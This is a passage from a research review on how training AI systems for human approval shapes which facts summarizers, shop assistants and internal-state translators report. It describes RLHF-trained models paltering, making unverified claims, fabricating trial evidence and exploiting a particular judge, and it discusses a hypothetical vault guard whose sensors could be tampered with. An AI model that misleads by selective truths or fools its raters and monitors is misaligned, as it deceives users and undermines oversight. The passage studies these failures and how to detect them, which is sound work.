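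RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the models mostly still had the information but were less committed to reporting it. This makes the experiment more relevant to summaries, where the concern is also that a model has the facts but doesn't report them. But the shopping index only counts explicit claims. An assistant that told the truth whenever it mentioned the feature, and otherwise changed the subject to the price, could have a perfect index.

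### Paltering in the shop

To cover cases like this, the researchers used a language model, o3-mini, to label replies for paltering and three other faults: unverified claims, empty rhetoric and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "may help"). In their example of paltering, a user needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Two of the three products have one, and the cheaper of these costs $302. The third costs $268, and its filter type isn't specified. Before RLHF, Llama 3 8B recommended the $302 vacuum. Afterwards it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". The new reply mentioned that this vacuum has a cord, so the battery can't run out, and no bag, so it is easy to empty. It left out that the filter type was unspecified and that the $302 vacuum definitely had a HEPA filter.

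The reply about the vacuum is much like the message about passing tests in the earlier release example, because true and welcome facts replaced the one fact that mattered. But the reply also called the vacuum a popular choice among customers, which nothing in the assistant's information supported, so even the paper's own illustration of paltering combines selecting true facts with inventing a claim.

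In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after RLHF and unverified claims by 55.6%, while the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The paper doesn't specify whether the first two increases are relative or in percentage points. A relative increase of 57.8% could mean a rise from 20% of replies to about 32%, while an increase of 57.8 points would mean that most replies contained paltering after training and at most 42% did before.

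Paltering increased much less outside the shopping scenarios. It rose by 7.9% in 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, such as financial advisers and car salespeople, and by 4.1% on political questions. The trained models came from the same earlier project as the shopping scenarios, so those scenarios probably resemble the models' training, and the other two tests probably show how far the behavior spreads beyond it. The shopping figures therefore probably don't apply to a general assistant.

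Prompts can also increase paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. GPT-4o-mini paltered 9.7% more when told to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, and 11.5% more when told to reason before answering.

The researchers also estimated how much each fault harmed users. They scored the decisions that evaluators made after talking to the assistant, and fitted the equation

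Y = β₀ + β_E E + β_W W + β_P P + β_U U + ε,

where Y is the value of the decision to the user and E, W, P and U are 1 if the reply contained empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering or unverified claims. Each β is the change in value that goes with one fault when the other three stay the same.

| Fault | Effect on decision value before RLHF | Effect on decision value after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
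| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |

Before training, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm. After training, paltering was clearly the most harmful of the four. This is the best evidence in the paper that selection matters in its own right, because the equation separates the effect of paltering from that of unverified claims in the same reply. It doesn't fully establish that paltering caused the bad decisions, since the equation leaves out whether the product had the feature. Assistants presumably palter more when the product is unsuitable, which is also when users are most likely to choose badly.

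All of this depends on the labels, and the labels for paltering are weak. In a check with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each fault in each of 30 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.03 and 0.18 for the four faults and 0.11 for paltering. The AI judge matched the majority on paltering in 70% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed, but those are the easy cases. In a second check, participants agreed with the judge's verdicts on paltering 92% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, which may have swayed them.

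People might have disagreed so much because they saw the user's question and the assistant's reply, but not the information the assistant had started with. They often couldn't know what it had left out.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

Other researchers have rewarded persuasion explicitly, which applies more pressure than ratings do and makes the effects easier to see.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* uses records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. The prosecutor is supposed to choose evidence from a fixed list, so the researchers can distinguish fabrication (adding evidence that isn't on the list) from misrepresentation (distorting evidence that is). The reward is the change in the juror's belief that the defendant is guilty, plus a small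 bonus for correct formatting.

Training a model with 4 billion parameters increased the average change it produced in a juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 when the juror started at 0.1. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the model more often misrepresented the evidence it had. Both fabrication and misrepresentation were associated with larger changes in belief, but so were some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between the two kinds of strategy.

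The researchers tried four remedies:

- **Guidance** in the prompt about which strategies were acceptable reduced misaligned strategies by 6% to 14% before training, but the models soon went back to them once training started.
- **Clean demonstrations**, which the models imitated before reinforcement learning, reduced them by 16% to 45% at first, and this effect also faded.
- **A penalty** for each misaligned strategy cut their number by more than half. With guidance and demonstrations from a stronger model as well, the cut was 60% to 72%. The models also became less persuasive than models trained without the penalty.
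- **Practice at detecting fabrication** made the models almost perfect at recognizing invented evidence, but they used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

The last result matters for summarizers because a model can distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones and still make the unsupported ones when training rewards them.

The penalty mostly reduced coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, and was less effective against distortion. It also doesn't directly target omission, since leaving out evidence that favors the defendant isn't among the 11 misaligned strategies the paper lists, although the judge might count some omissions as misrepresentation. Allowing omission makes sense for a prosecutor, whose job is to argue one side. But if a developer penalized a summarizer in the same way, its summaries could contain fewer lies while their choice of facts stayed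 just as slanted or became more so.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied human listeners, whereas the listener in this experiment was a language model. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 models, most of which were instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then used best-of-n sampling, generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sending the one predicted to be most persuasive.

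Selecting replies for persuasiveness moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points out of 100 with open models, but by only 0.6 with models that commercial developers had already trained. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, so there was less to choose between. The selected replies from open models contained about one more checkable claim per conversation. Across the persuasion strategies they tested, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10.

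People found the models convincing because they supplied so many facts, but the changes in training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The study checked each claim separately, so it doesn't show whether the true ones together gave a fair picture.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also links persuasion to the number of claims. AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, but restricting how much the AI could say brought it down to the human level. A summarizer with a strict length limit likewise can't persuade people by saying more, so any gain in persuasiveness has to come from better wording or a different choice of facts.

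Preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than at an earlier stage of training. Further training on pairs of arguments, one more persuasive than the other, added just 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant benefit from imitation but a clear one from the reward model. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. But Dalmiere and colleagues trained on a fixed set of existing arguments, while Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was used to choose between new replies to a particular person, which seems like a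 much better way to find out what works.

### When lying is easier than paltering

If persuasive systems mostly lie, their selection of true facts may be a minor problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to defend. Most advisers were language models, and some were other participants.

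When language models defended a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. Across all 3,563 conversations, with model and human advisers, only 51 (1.4%) contained misleading statements and no false ones. The 3,563 include conversations in which the adviser defended the right answer and had little reason to mislead. Even if all 51 came from the roughly 1,480 conversations in which a model defended a wrong answer, the share would be 3.4%.

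This is good evidence that a model told to defend a wrong answer won't restrict itself to true statements. It is much weaker evidence about summarizers, partly because the experiment didn't train these advisers on ratings of their advice. They were following instructions and faced no penalty for lying. Raters who can check a summary against its source will penalize false statements, but may not penalize a misleading choice of true ones.

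The questions also left little room to mislead with true facts. One asked when a jar of sourdough starter is half full if the starter doubles every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and it is hard to think of a true fact that would support the alternative, day 5. Models that had to defend day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. By contrast, a news article or a machine's record of its own work usually contains many true facts that support different conclusions.

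The labels are another weakness. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the conversations, and counted misleading omissions together with misdirection and other tricks. In a validation test, agreement between two human raters was 0.36 for misleading statements, the lowest of any category, compared with 0.76 for false ones. If people often miss misleading statements, the true figure could be higher than 1.4%.

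When participants initially disagreed with a model, the odds that it would persuade them were about 50% higher in conversations that contained misleading statements. False statements had no significant link to persuasion. The researchers didn't assign strategies at random, so other differences between the conversations may explain the result. If misleading statements are both more effective and harder to spot than false ones, training on ratings would tend to favor them wherever the source offers enough material.

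### Measuring what a summary leaves out

The shopping experiment comes closest to showing that training for approval changes which facts a model reports, but it can't cleanly separate omissions from false claims. A better test would record whether the model reports particular facts.

Liang and colleagues gave two models they hadn't trained, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, unwelcome facts about products, such as a home automation device's connection problems, and checked whether the replies disclosed them. Disclosure had almost no correlation with whether the model believed the fact, giving a Bullshit Index above 0.95 for both. But all the facts were true and the prompts stated them, so the models' beliefs probably didn't vary much. Without variation in belief, even an assistant that disclosed nearly everything could have an index close to 1. The disclosure rate before and after training would have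 been more informative.

In the paper's sample replies, the assistants usually mentioned the bad news but softened it. A salesperson's assistant admitted that a used car's engine misfires, then suggested that this "may be an easy fix for someone handy". The reply about the home automation device listed five attractions before mentioning the connection problems. A model with no length limit can please its user by burying a fact instead of omitting it, but a two-sentence summary is too short for that.

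For summaries themselves, the closest measurement is the coverage score in OpenAI's 2020 experiment. The score improved with training, but it measures how much of the important content a summary includes, not whether the missing content is disproportionately unwelcome.

To test whether training for approval changes which true facts are told, researchers could list the facts in each source, then have one group of people rate how much each fact matters to a reader's decision and another group rate how welcome it is. They would then compare how often summaries include the important facts of each kind before and after training. In a hypothetical example, training raises the inclusion of important welcome facts from 60% to 75% and of equally important unwelcome ones from 60% to 65%. Coverage improves for both, and labelers would be right to prefer the new summaries. But the summaries now include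 the welcome facts more often than the unwelcome ones, by 10 percentage points, and neither the coverage score nor a check for false statements would detect this difference.

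## Do better-informed judges bring back faithful selection?

More ratings won't help if the judges don't know what a summary left out, so researchers have tried giving them more information. Some have replaced the judges with an automatic check against the source, but this solves a different problem.

### Books in parts

A labeler can read a Reddit post before comparing two summaries of it, but reading a novel first is impractical. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that having labelers read whole books would have made each judgment more than 50 times as expensive. They instead split each book into passages of about 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized batches of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and typically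 went through four rounds.

Labelers compared pairs of summaries at every level, and training used a reward model and reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's earlier work. Above the lowest level, labelers saw only the lower-level summaries given to the model and judged each new summary against them.

This reduces rater error within each step, because the labeler can read everything the model read. It reduces error in the summary of the whole book much less. If the summary of one passage omits a clue, labelers at later steps can't know that it is missing, and one who follows the instructions may give the next summary full marks. If every round kept 90% of the important facts, only 66% would remain after four rounds, even though no labeler saw a summary that lost more than a tenth of the important facts in its input.

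Labelers read 40 popular new books and rated summaries of them. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries, but on average they were much worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. The researchers also worried that summaries could miss themes like slowly growing resentment, where each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

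"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" notes that labelers would ideally have consulted the original text when the lower-level summaries were confusing. One obstacle was that the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models can read an entire novel, so a reward model no longer has to work from summaries of summaries, but human labelers still need days to read the book.

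### A critic for the rater

A rater who can't read everything carefully may still be able to check a criticism of a summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

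That complaint is about an omission, as were most of the model's critiques. A critic like this could therefore help raters catch omissions, which they tend to miss.

In the main experiment, labelers listed the flaws they could find in summaries of fairly long passages, with or without eight critiques from the model. Another labeler had written some of the summaries to mislead, planting a flaw that was hard to detect and recording what it was. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is probably real.

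The critiques barely slowed the labelers down and didn't seem to make them accept invalid complaints. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws labelers found with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those found without them. The critiques also lowered the average rating of ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

This help reduces rater error directly, but labelers who had it still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also didn't train a summarizer on the better-informed ratings. A summarizer trained that way might learn to make omissions that the critic misses too. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their critiques improved even faster. The researchers didn't know whether this would hold if both the summarizer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.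 They also found that models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to say what the flaw was, and this problem didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

### Opposing advocates

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single advocate, called a consultant, that argues for an answer they assign, which is wrong half the time. The consultant is an extreme version of a summarizer trained for approval, because it controls what the judge learns about the source and is rewarded only when the judge believes it.

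Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared the two arrangements on stories from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension test that Wen and colleagues had used. Only the advocates could read the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Both arrangements had the same overall word limit, so a debate didn't give the judge more to read.

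| What the judge had besides the question and two answers | Accuracy of language-model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 60% |
| A single advocate | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing advocates | 76% | 88% |

People who went wrong after hearing a single advocate had most often failed to get the key quotations out of an advocate for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes a similar problem in an earlier experiment with human advocates, where many errors arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote what the other side left out. When debates failed, it was mostly because the advocate for the right answer chose its quotations badly.

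Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by best-of-n sampling with a scoring model that hadn't read the story. Selecting for approval in this way made judges less accurate when an advocate argued alone, because advocates for wrong answers gained more than advocates for right ones, but more accurate when an opponent argued the other side.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates and another to persuade as a single advocate. The reward was the confidence of a judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on earlier judgments of debates and single advocates. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training also made the single advocate more convincing,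 and the judge accepted its answer about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

Accuracy didn't fall either, unlike in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. This may be because Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest single advocates more than 90% of the time, whereas Arnesen and colleagues had trained theirs to agree less readily. A more skeptical judge apparently reduces the harm from persuasion but doesn't make persuasion informative.

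After training, debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story, while single advocates quoted 70% fewer, though the latter result was barely significant. The single advocates mostly repeated the same quotations in their second speech. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with an untrained GPT-4o judge. The correlation between success with the first judge and success with the second was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for single advocates. The single advocates had probably learned tricks that worked on one particular judge, which is equivalent to exploiting reward-model error. Debate seems to discourage this, as well as reducing the rater error that comes from hearing only one side.

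How much of the benefit comes from the arguing? Arnesen and colleagues separated it into steps:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single advocate for one answer | 68% |
| An advocate for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| An advocate for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate, in which the advocates could answer each other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing a case for both answers. Judges were also as accurate in debates without rebuttals as in debates with them. Adding a second summary that makes the opposite case might therefore provide most of the benefit. In the release example, an engineer who read both the reassuring message and the faithful one would know all four facts and arrive at 0.30. But two messages take up twice the space, and a reader with room for only two facts would still depend on somebody's selection.

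In these experiments, the judge couldn't see the source at all. An opponent can also help a judge who sees everything but isn't skilled enough to evaluate it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with the whole problem in view. A critic could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts, mostly because the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement.

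In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer less often after a critic had responded, and treated the disagreement as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

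Human judges also seem to benefit on harder material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess, recording their answers before and after either a debate or a single advocate's case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single advocate it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and some of its gain could be regression to the mean. The weaker AI judges didn't show this improvement, so developers who want to automate the judging can't assume that results with people will carry over.

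This also depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right.

### Rating after the consequences

Another way to inform raters is to ask for their ratings after they have seen the results. Buyers who have just heard a reassuring description of a vacuum cleaner can only guess whether it will do the job, and the description influences their guess, but they will know once they have used it at home.

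The simulated shop described earlier comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested this idea by training shop assistants on feedback from a customer played by a 70-billion-parameter language model. For ordinary RLHF, the customer compared two assistants right after talking to them. For the alternative, the customer chose a product and found out whether it had the required feature before comparing the assistants. The researchers call this hindsight simulation because the outcome is generated by a model instead of a real purchase.

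They measured the result for the user with a simple score:

- 0 if the user buys nothing;
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid.

In the earlier example, the cheapest vacuum known to have a HEPA filter cost $302. A user who bought it would score 1, and one who bought a suitable model for $604 would score 0.5. Buying the $268 vacuum would score −1 if it turned out not to have a HEPA filter.

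Two hundred people then used the two trained assistants, ten per assistant in each of ten scenarios. They rated their assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
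| Value of the decision to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of users who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a developer relying on them would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. Yet users of the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

Hindsight reduces rater error because the rating depends less on what the assistant led the user to expect. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the model that simulates outcomes makes mistakes. That model isn't given the assistant's message, so the assistant can't get a better rating by influencing the simulated outcome. This is an advantage over a reward model, which scores the same text that the policy is learning to improve.

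But an outcome exposes an omission only if it depends on the missing fact and the rater learns the outcome. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that failed to mention a suitable product could have been rated no lower for it. The shopping task is also an easy case because one feature determines whether the purchase was a mistake. An engineer who releases the online shop's new code without refund tests may see nothing go wrong for weeks, and would then rate the reassuring message highly. Hindsight feedback would need many such releases, or a simulation realistic enough to include occasional serious failures.

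### Checking every sentence

The methods described so far rely on a judge who forms an overall opinion of each summary. Researchers who mainly want to stop summarizers from inventing things often drop this judge and instead reward summaries for agreeing with the source.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had models write pairs of similar summaries. They scored each summary's consistency with the source using two automatic measures, kept only the pairs on which both measures agreed, and then trained the models to prefer the more consistent summary. The table gives results on Reddit posts, using a different consistency measure, AlignScore. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the consistency-trained summary to the RLHF one for overall quality.

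| Model | AlignScore before either training | After RLHF | After consistency training | Comparisons won against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2% |

RLHF made the summaries less consistent by this measure, though a second measure rose slightly for GPT-J. Consistency training made them more consistent, but GPT-4o-mini still chose the RLHF summaries in most comparisons. When Ye and colleagues asked for its reasons, it mostly cited the greater detail in the RLHF summaries. The consistency-trained models had left details out, which reduced the risk of getting one wrong.

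Ye and colleagues consider some of those details unnecessary, and they may be right. GPT-4o-mini isn't a human reader, and a judge can prefer detail for its own sake. Nobody checked whether the missing details mattered to readers. But the way AlignScore works explains why a summarizer might drop them. It splits the summary into n pieces and the source into pieces of its own, then computes

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ a(sᵢ, dⱼ),

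where a(sᵢ, dⱼ) measures how well piece j of the source supports piece i of the summary. The sum runs over the summary only. If an important part of the source matches nothing in the summary, the score doesn't change.

Leaving things out can even raise the average support score. Suppose four sentences have support of 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, for an average of 0.93. Deleting the last two raises the average to 0.985, even if they contained the most important news. The two training measures also compare each summary sentence with the source, so they don't detect omissions either. In the release example, all three messages consist of facts from the source, so a perfect consistency check would give the reassuring message and the faithful one the same full score.

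Consistency rewards therefore address raters' failure to notice fabrications, but not their failure to notice omissions. They also introduce their own errors, since the automatic measures are imperfect substitutes for a careful reader.

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used automatic detectors to find unsupported statements in hospital discharge instructions, had a model revise them, and trained it to prefer the revised versions. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each set of instructions counted 15 unsupported or wrong facts after this training, down from 29. Training the model to imitate clinician-written instructions had instead raised the count to 57.

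The clinicians sorted these errors into 11 categories, such as unsupported medications and contradicted facts, none of which covered omissions. Instructions that failed to tell a patient to stop taking a drug would have counted as error-free. Some signs suggest that the summaries didn't lose content. One detector could also flag missing content, and clinicians' relevance scores rose from 3.23 to 3.90. But a relevance score reflects a general impression, so one missing instruction might not lower it.

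Consistency training may also matter less as models improve. For *TrueBrief* (2026), Lakara, Shi and Silavong created bad examples by inserting false facts into good summaries, and trained models to prefer the originals. A faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for one with 7 billion. The larger model's completeness score, which a language model assigned separately, rose from 3.30 to 3.80, but imitating good summaries was enough to reach 3.79 without the preference training. Preference training could be expected to add little to completeness, because the bad examples were not designed to target missing facts. The same technique could target omission by deleting an important fact from a good summary and training the model to prefer the complete version.

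A different approach is to score coverage explicitly. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) generated several summaries, split them into sentences and assembled a new summary from the best ones. They scored each sentence on how well it captured the source's main content and how well the source supported it, and they penalized repetition. For Llama 3 8B on groups of news articles, AlignScore rose from 59.0 to 72.6. Human raters preferred the assembled summaries and found them more consistent and relevant, though slightly less coherent.

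These summaries gained in both consistency and popularity, so the trade-off that Ye and colleagues found isn't inevitable. But the coverage score is higher for sentences that resemble the source as a whole. In a long report about completed work, a single admission that nobody tested refunds would probably score low because it resembles very little else in the report, however much it mattered to the decision.

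### Questions for the reader

To detect an omission, a test has to start from the source. One such test uses questions that the source answers, and compares the answers of a reader who has only the summary with those of someone who has read the full source. Ye and colleagues describe an existing family of checks that takes its questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source. Those checks catch invented claims but miss omissions, because their questions don't cover anything the summary left out.

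For yes-or-no questions, the loss from reading only the summary could be

loss = Σ_q w_q × (b_q(summary) − b_q(source))²,

where b_q is the probability that a reader assigns to "yes" on question q, and w_q is the importance of the question. The squared errors in the release example are this loss for the single question of whether the release is safe. The test therefore separates the reassuring message from the faithful one, which a sentence-by-sentence check can't do.

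Wu and colleagues ran this type of test on their book summarizer. The questions, about books and film scripts, came from an existing collection and were written from Wikipedia plot summaries. A question-answering model answered them using only the machine-written summaries. Its answers scored 18.5 for overlap with the correct answers when it had only the final summary, and 21.0 when it had the longer summaries from one level below, so the last round of compression had evidently removed some answers. The best system with access to the full text scored 32.0.

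Some of that last difference comes from the question-answering model's errors rather than from omissions, since Wu and colleagues got much worse results with smaller models. The same model should answer the questions from both the summary and the full source, much as Perez and colleagues compared people's answers from selected sentences with answers from the whole passage.

The choice of questions also matters, because questions based on Wikipedia plot summaries test what Wikipedia's editors found important, which may be quite different from what a particular reader needs. If the summarizer can predict the questions, it may learn to answer those and neglect everything else, so developers would have to draw questions from a large and changing set. People who know what readers will use the summary for should help write the questions.

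None of the four consistency projects used such a test as a reward. Ye and colleagues left out question-based measures, partly because they are expensive to run. Training on how well a reader answers questions from the summary would reward faithful selection more directly than anything else in this section, but in practice the reader would have to be a model, so reward-model error would return. The summarizer might learn wording that leads the model to the right answers but tells a person nothing. Developers could check for this by giving people the same summaries and questions, much as Arnesen and colleagues tested their advocates with a second judge. Another option is to have the model reconstruct the source from the summary, which removes the need to choose questions. Some learned translators are already trained this way.

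## What would approval training do to a translator of machine states?

A rater's chance of catching a bad summary depends on how much of the source they can read. The labelers in the earlier experiments could read at least some of the source, or summaries of it, but a person rating a translation of a neural network's internal state can't read the source at all.

### A judge who can't read the source

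Suppose a translator receives a machine state s and writes a message m, and raters score the message knowing nothing else about s. Their score r(m) then depends on the message alone. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π(m | s) ∝ π₀(m | s) × exp(r(m) / β),

where π₀ is the translator before this training and ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor exp(r(m) / β) is the same for every state. Ratings can therefore make some messages more common and others rarer, but they can't teach the translator which message goes with which state. Without the penalty, the best policy sends the top-rated message every time.

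Suppose the starting translator in the release example is good, sending the faithful message (payment failures, skipped refund tests) 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. After training with the ratings given earlier and β = 0.5, it would send the reassuring message 59% of the time and the faithful one 36%.

Raters who care only about accuracy can have a similar effect. Suppose agents skip the refund tests in 5% of jobs. The translator reports 90% of these cases, but also reports skipped tests in 10% of the jobs where the agent ran them. The probability that a report of skipped tests is true is then 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A sensible rater would give such a report a low rating because it is probably wrong, and training would teach the translator to stop making these reports.

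Raters usually have some other evidence, such as a log or the finished code. They can then reward messages that agree with this evidence, but claims about anything it doesn't show remain unchecked.

This resembles the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which the reward model scored arguments about a story without seeing the story. Chandna and colleagues called that a major bug, and in question answering a developer can fix it by supplying the text. But a translator's judge normally has no equivalent of the story to check against. A developer could give the reward model the raw state, but its training labels would still come from people who couldn't read that state.

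That is an inference from stories to machine states, and the evidence for it is mixed. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the story again but kept their newer model and prompts, the policy didn't learn the truth, but it didn't become less accurate either. That policy also lacked most of the story, whereas a translator receives the whole state, so it has something true to report and could be more accurate. But it could also end up like the shop assistants that Liang and colleagues trained, which mostly still had the facts but often stopped reporting them.

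### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes a similar problem in theory, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the video so far from a vault camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

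Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. The search might pick one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video would look fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have modeled the tampering. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on an arms race between the sensors and the system they monitor.

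They would rather get the information out of the predictor. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

At least two very different reporters would do well in this training:

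- **A direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- **A human simulator** takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. If the diamond is stolen without leaving a trace that people would notice, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

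Any rater error favors the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem exists even without them. Training for approval makes the problem worse because it can include cases that people can't judge. Whenever raters are wrong, it rewards the translator for making the same mistake.

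Human simulation and persuasive selection are different failures. Suppose the agent skipped the refund tests but the log looks normal. If an engineer asks whether the tests were run, a human simulator will answer yes. A translator that only selects persuasively would leave the skipped tests out of its message but could answer the question truthfully. Direct questions therefore help against omission, if the engineer thinks of the right ones, but not against simulation.

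### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that can't produce a human simulator. They treat the search as a game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a situation where it could fail. The situation only has to be possible, so it doesn't show that the method would usually fail.

One set of proposals would improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose and label the resulting videos, knowing things that an observer would miss. If the operator could exploit any of a hundred software flaws, an observer might think of three and overlook the one the operator used. A reporter that simulates this observer would then give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks for all hundred flaws, would get these cases right and still miss an attack based on physics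 that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than explaining it. Christiano and colleagues compare a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. More speculatively, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people would no longer know how to label the videos.

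Other proposals leave the data alone and add a training penalty that should fall more heavily on human simulators.

| What training penalizes | Why direct translation might win | How it could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, not a full model of human reasoning | If the predictor's model is large enough, the dictionary becomes more complex than the human |
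| Computing time | It can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached | Simulating a person may be quick in the training cases |
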